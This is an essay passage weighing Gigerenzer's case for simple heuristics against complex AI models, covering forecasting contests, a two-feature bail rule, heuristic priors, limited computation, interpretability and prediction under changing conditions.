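In 2023, Gigerenzer asked why AI could beat the best chess players but still struggled with captchas, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. Programs now solve the common picture captchas, so that example is out of date. His general point about human affairs is also out of date as a comparison of people and machines. Questions about politics and economics are very unlike chess, and the most complex models now answer them roughly as well as the best human forecasters.

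His other two examples were always weak. He wrote that big data had failed to predict the 2008 financial crisis and Donald Trump's election in 2016, but most human experts failed to predict them too. A single surprise is also weak evidence about a forecaster's skill, because events with a 30 per cent chance should happen three times in ten. The recent contests measure skill much better because they contain many questions, but they can't show whether an AI system would foresee the kind of crisis that occurs once in several decades.

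The narrower claim, that a simple rule can match a complex model, has held up better. The two-feature bail rule still matches models that use 64 features, and the copied price remains hard to beat. In both cases, a small amount of information contains most of what anyone can predict, so the simple rule can do well even in a stable world.

### What is left for built-in heuristics

Even if Sutton is right and larger models keep improving, a heuristic could still help with small datasets, provided that more data can override it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compare a heuristic prior to a novice's rule of thumb, which experience gradually replaces. Such a prior works like an anchor whose weight shrinks as data arrive, so the designer doesn't have to decide when to switch methods, and it doesn't cause the plateau that Sutton warns about. Pretrained language models may also reduce the need for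 heuristics. A model trained on text about houses already has some basis for expecting an extra bedroom to raise the price, which is the kind of knowledge about cue directions that tallying needs.

Limited computing is a more lasting reason to use a heuristic. Sutton's argument is about the computation that becomes available over the years, but a battery-powered sensor has to decide with what it has now. Cassi runs searches and several large models for every question. If last week's figure gives nearly the same answer, Lieder and Griffiths's formula favours using it, even when computation is cheap.

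For decisions about bail or medical treatment, the people affected may also need to understand the reasons. Gigerenzer disputes the common belief that more interpretable models must be less accurate. He points out that a widely copied chart of this trade-off, from the American defence research agency DARPA, has no units on its axes and seems to be based on no data. He recommends building an understandable model first and accepting a more complex one only if it is substantially more accurate. This is good advice whether or not more data and computation make heuristics unnecessary, because it takes little work and can reveal that the complex model adds nothing. Explaining a complex model afterwards is a poor substitute, since the explanation may not reflect what the model actually did.

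It is harder to predict how well heuristics work when conditions change. Gigerenzer cites a Bank of England test in which equal weights predicted bank failures more accurately than the detailed risk weights used in international regulation. Precise weights fitted to one period can mislead in the next, which equal weights avoid. But a fixed rule can also go out of date, and satisficing and confirmation bias both make an agent slow to notice that a good option has turned bad. Favouring recent data lets an agent adapt quickly, but only after the figures have changed. A language model that searches the news could find reports of a new virus or a bank run before either appeared in official statistics, much as the parent in Gigerenzer's example learned about the crocodile from a neighbour.
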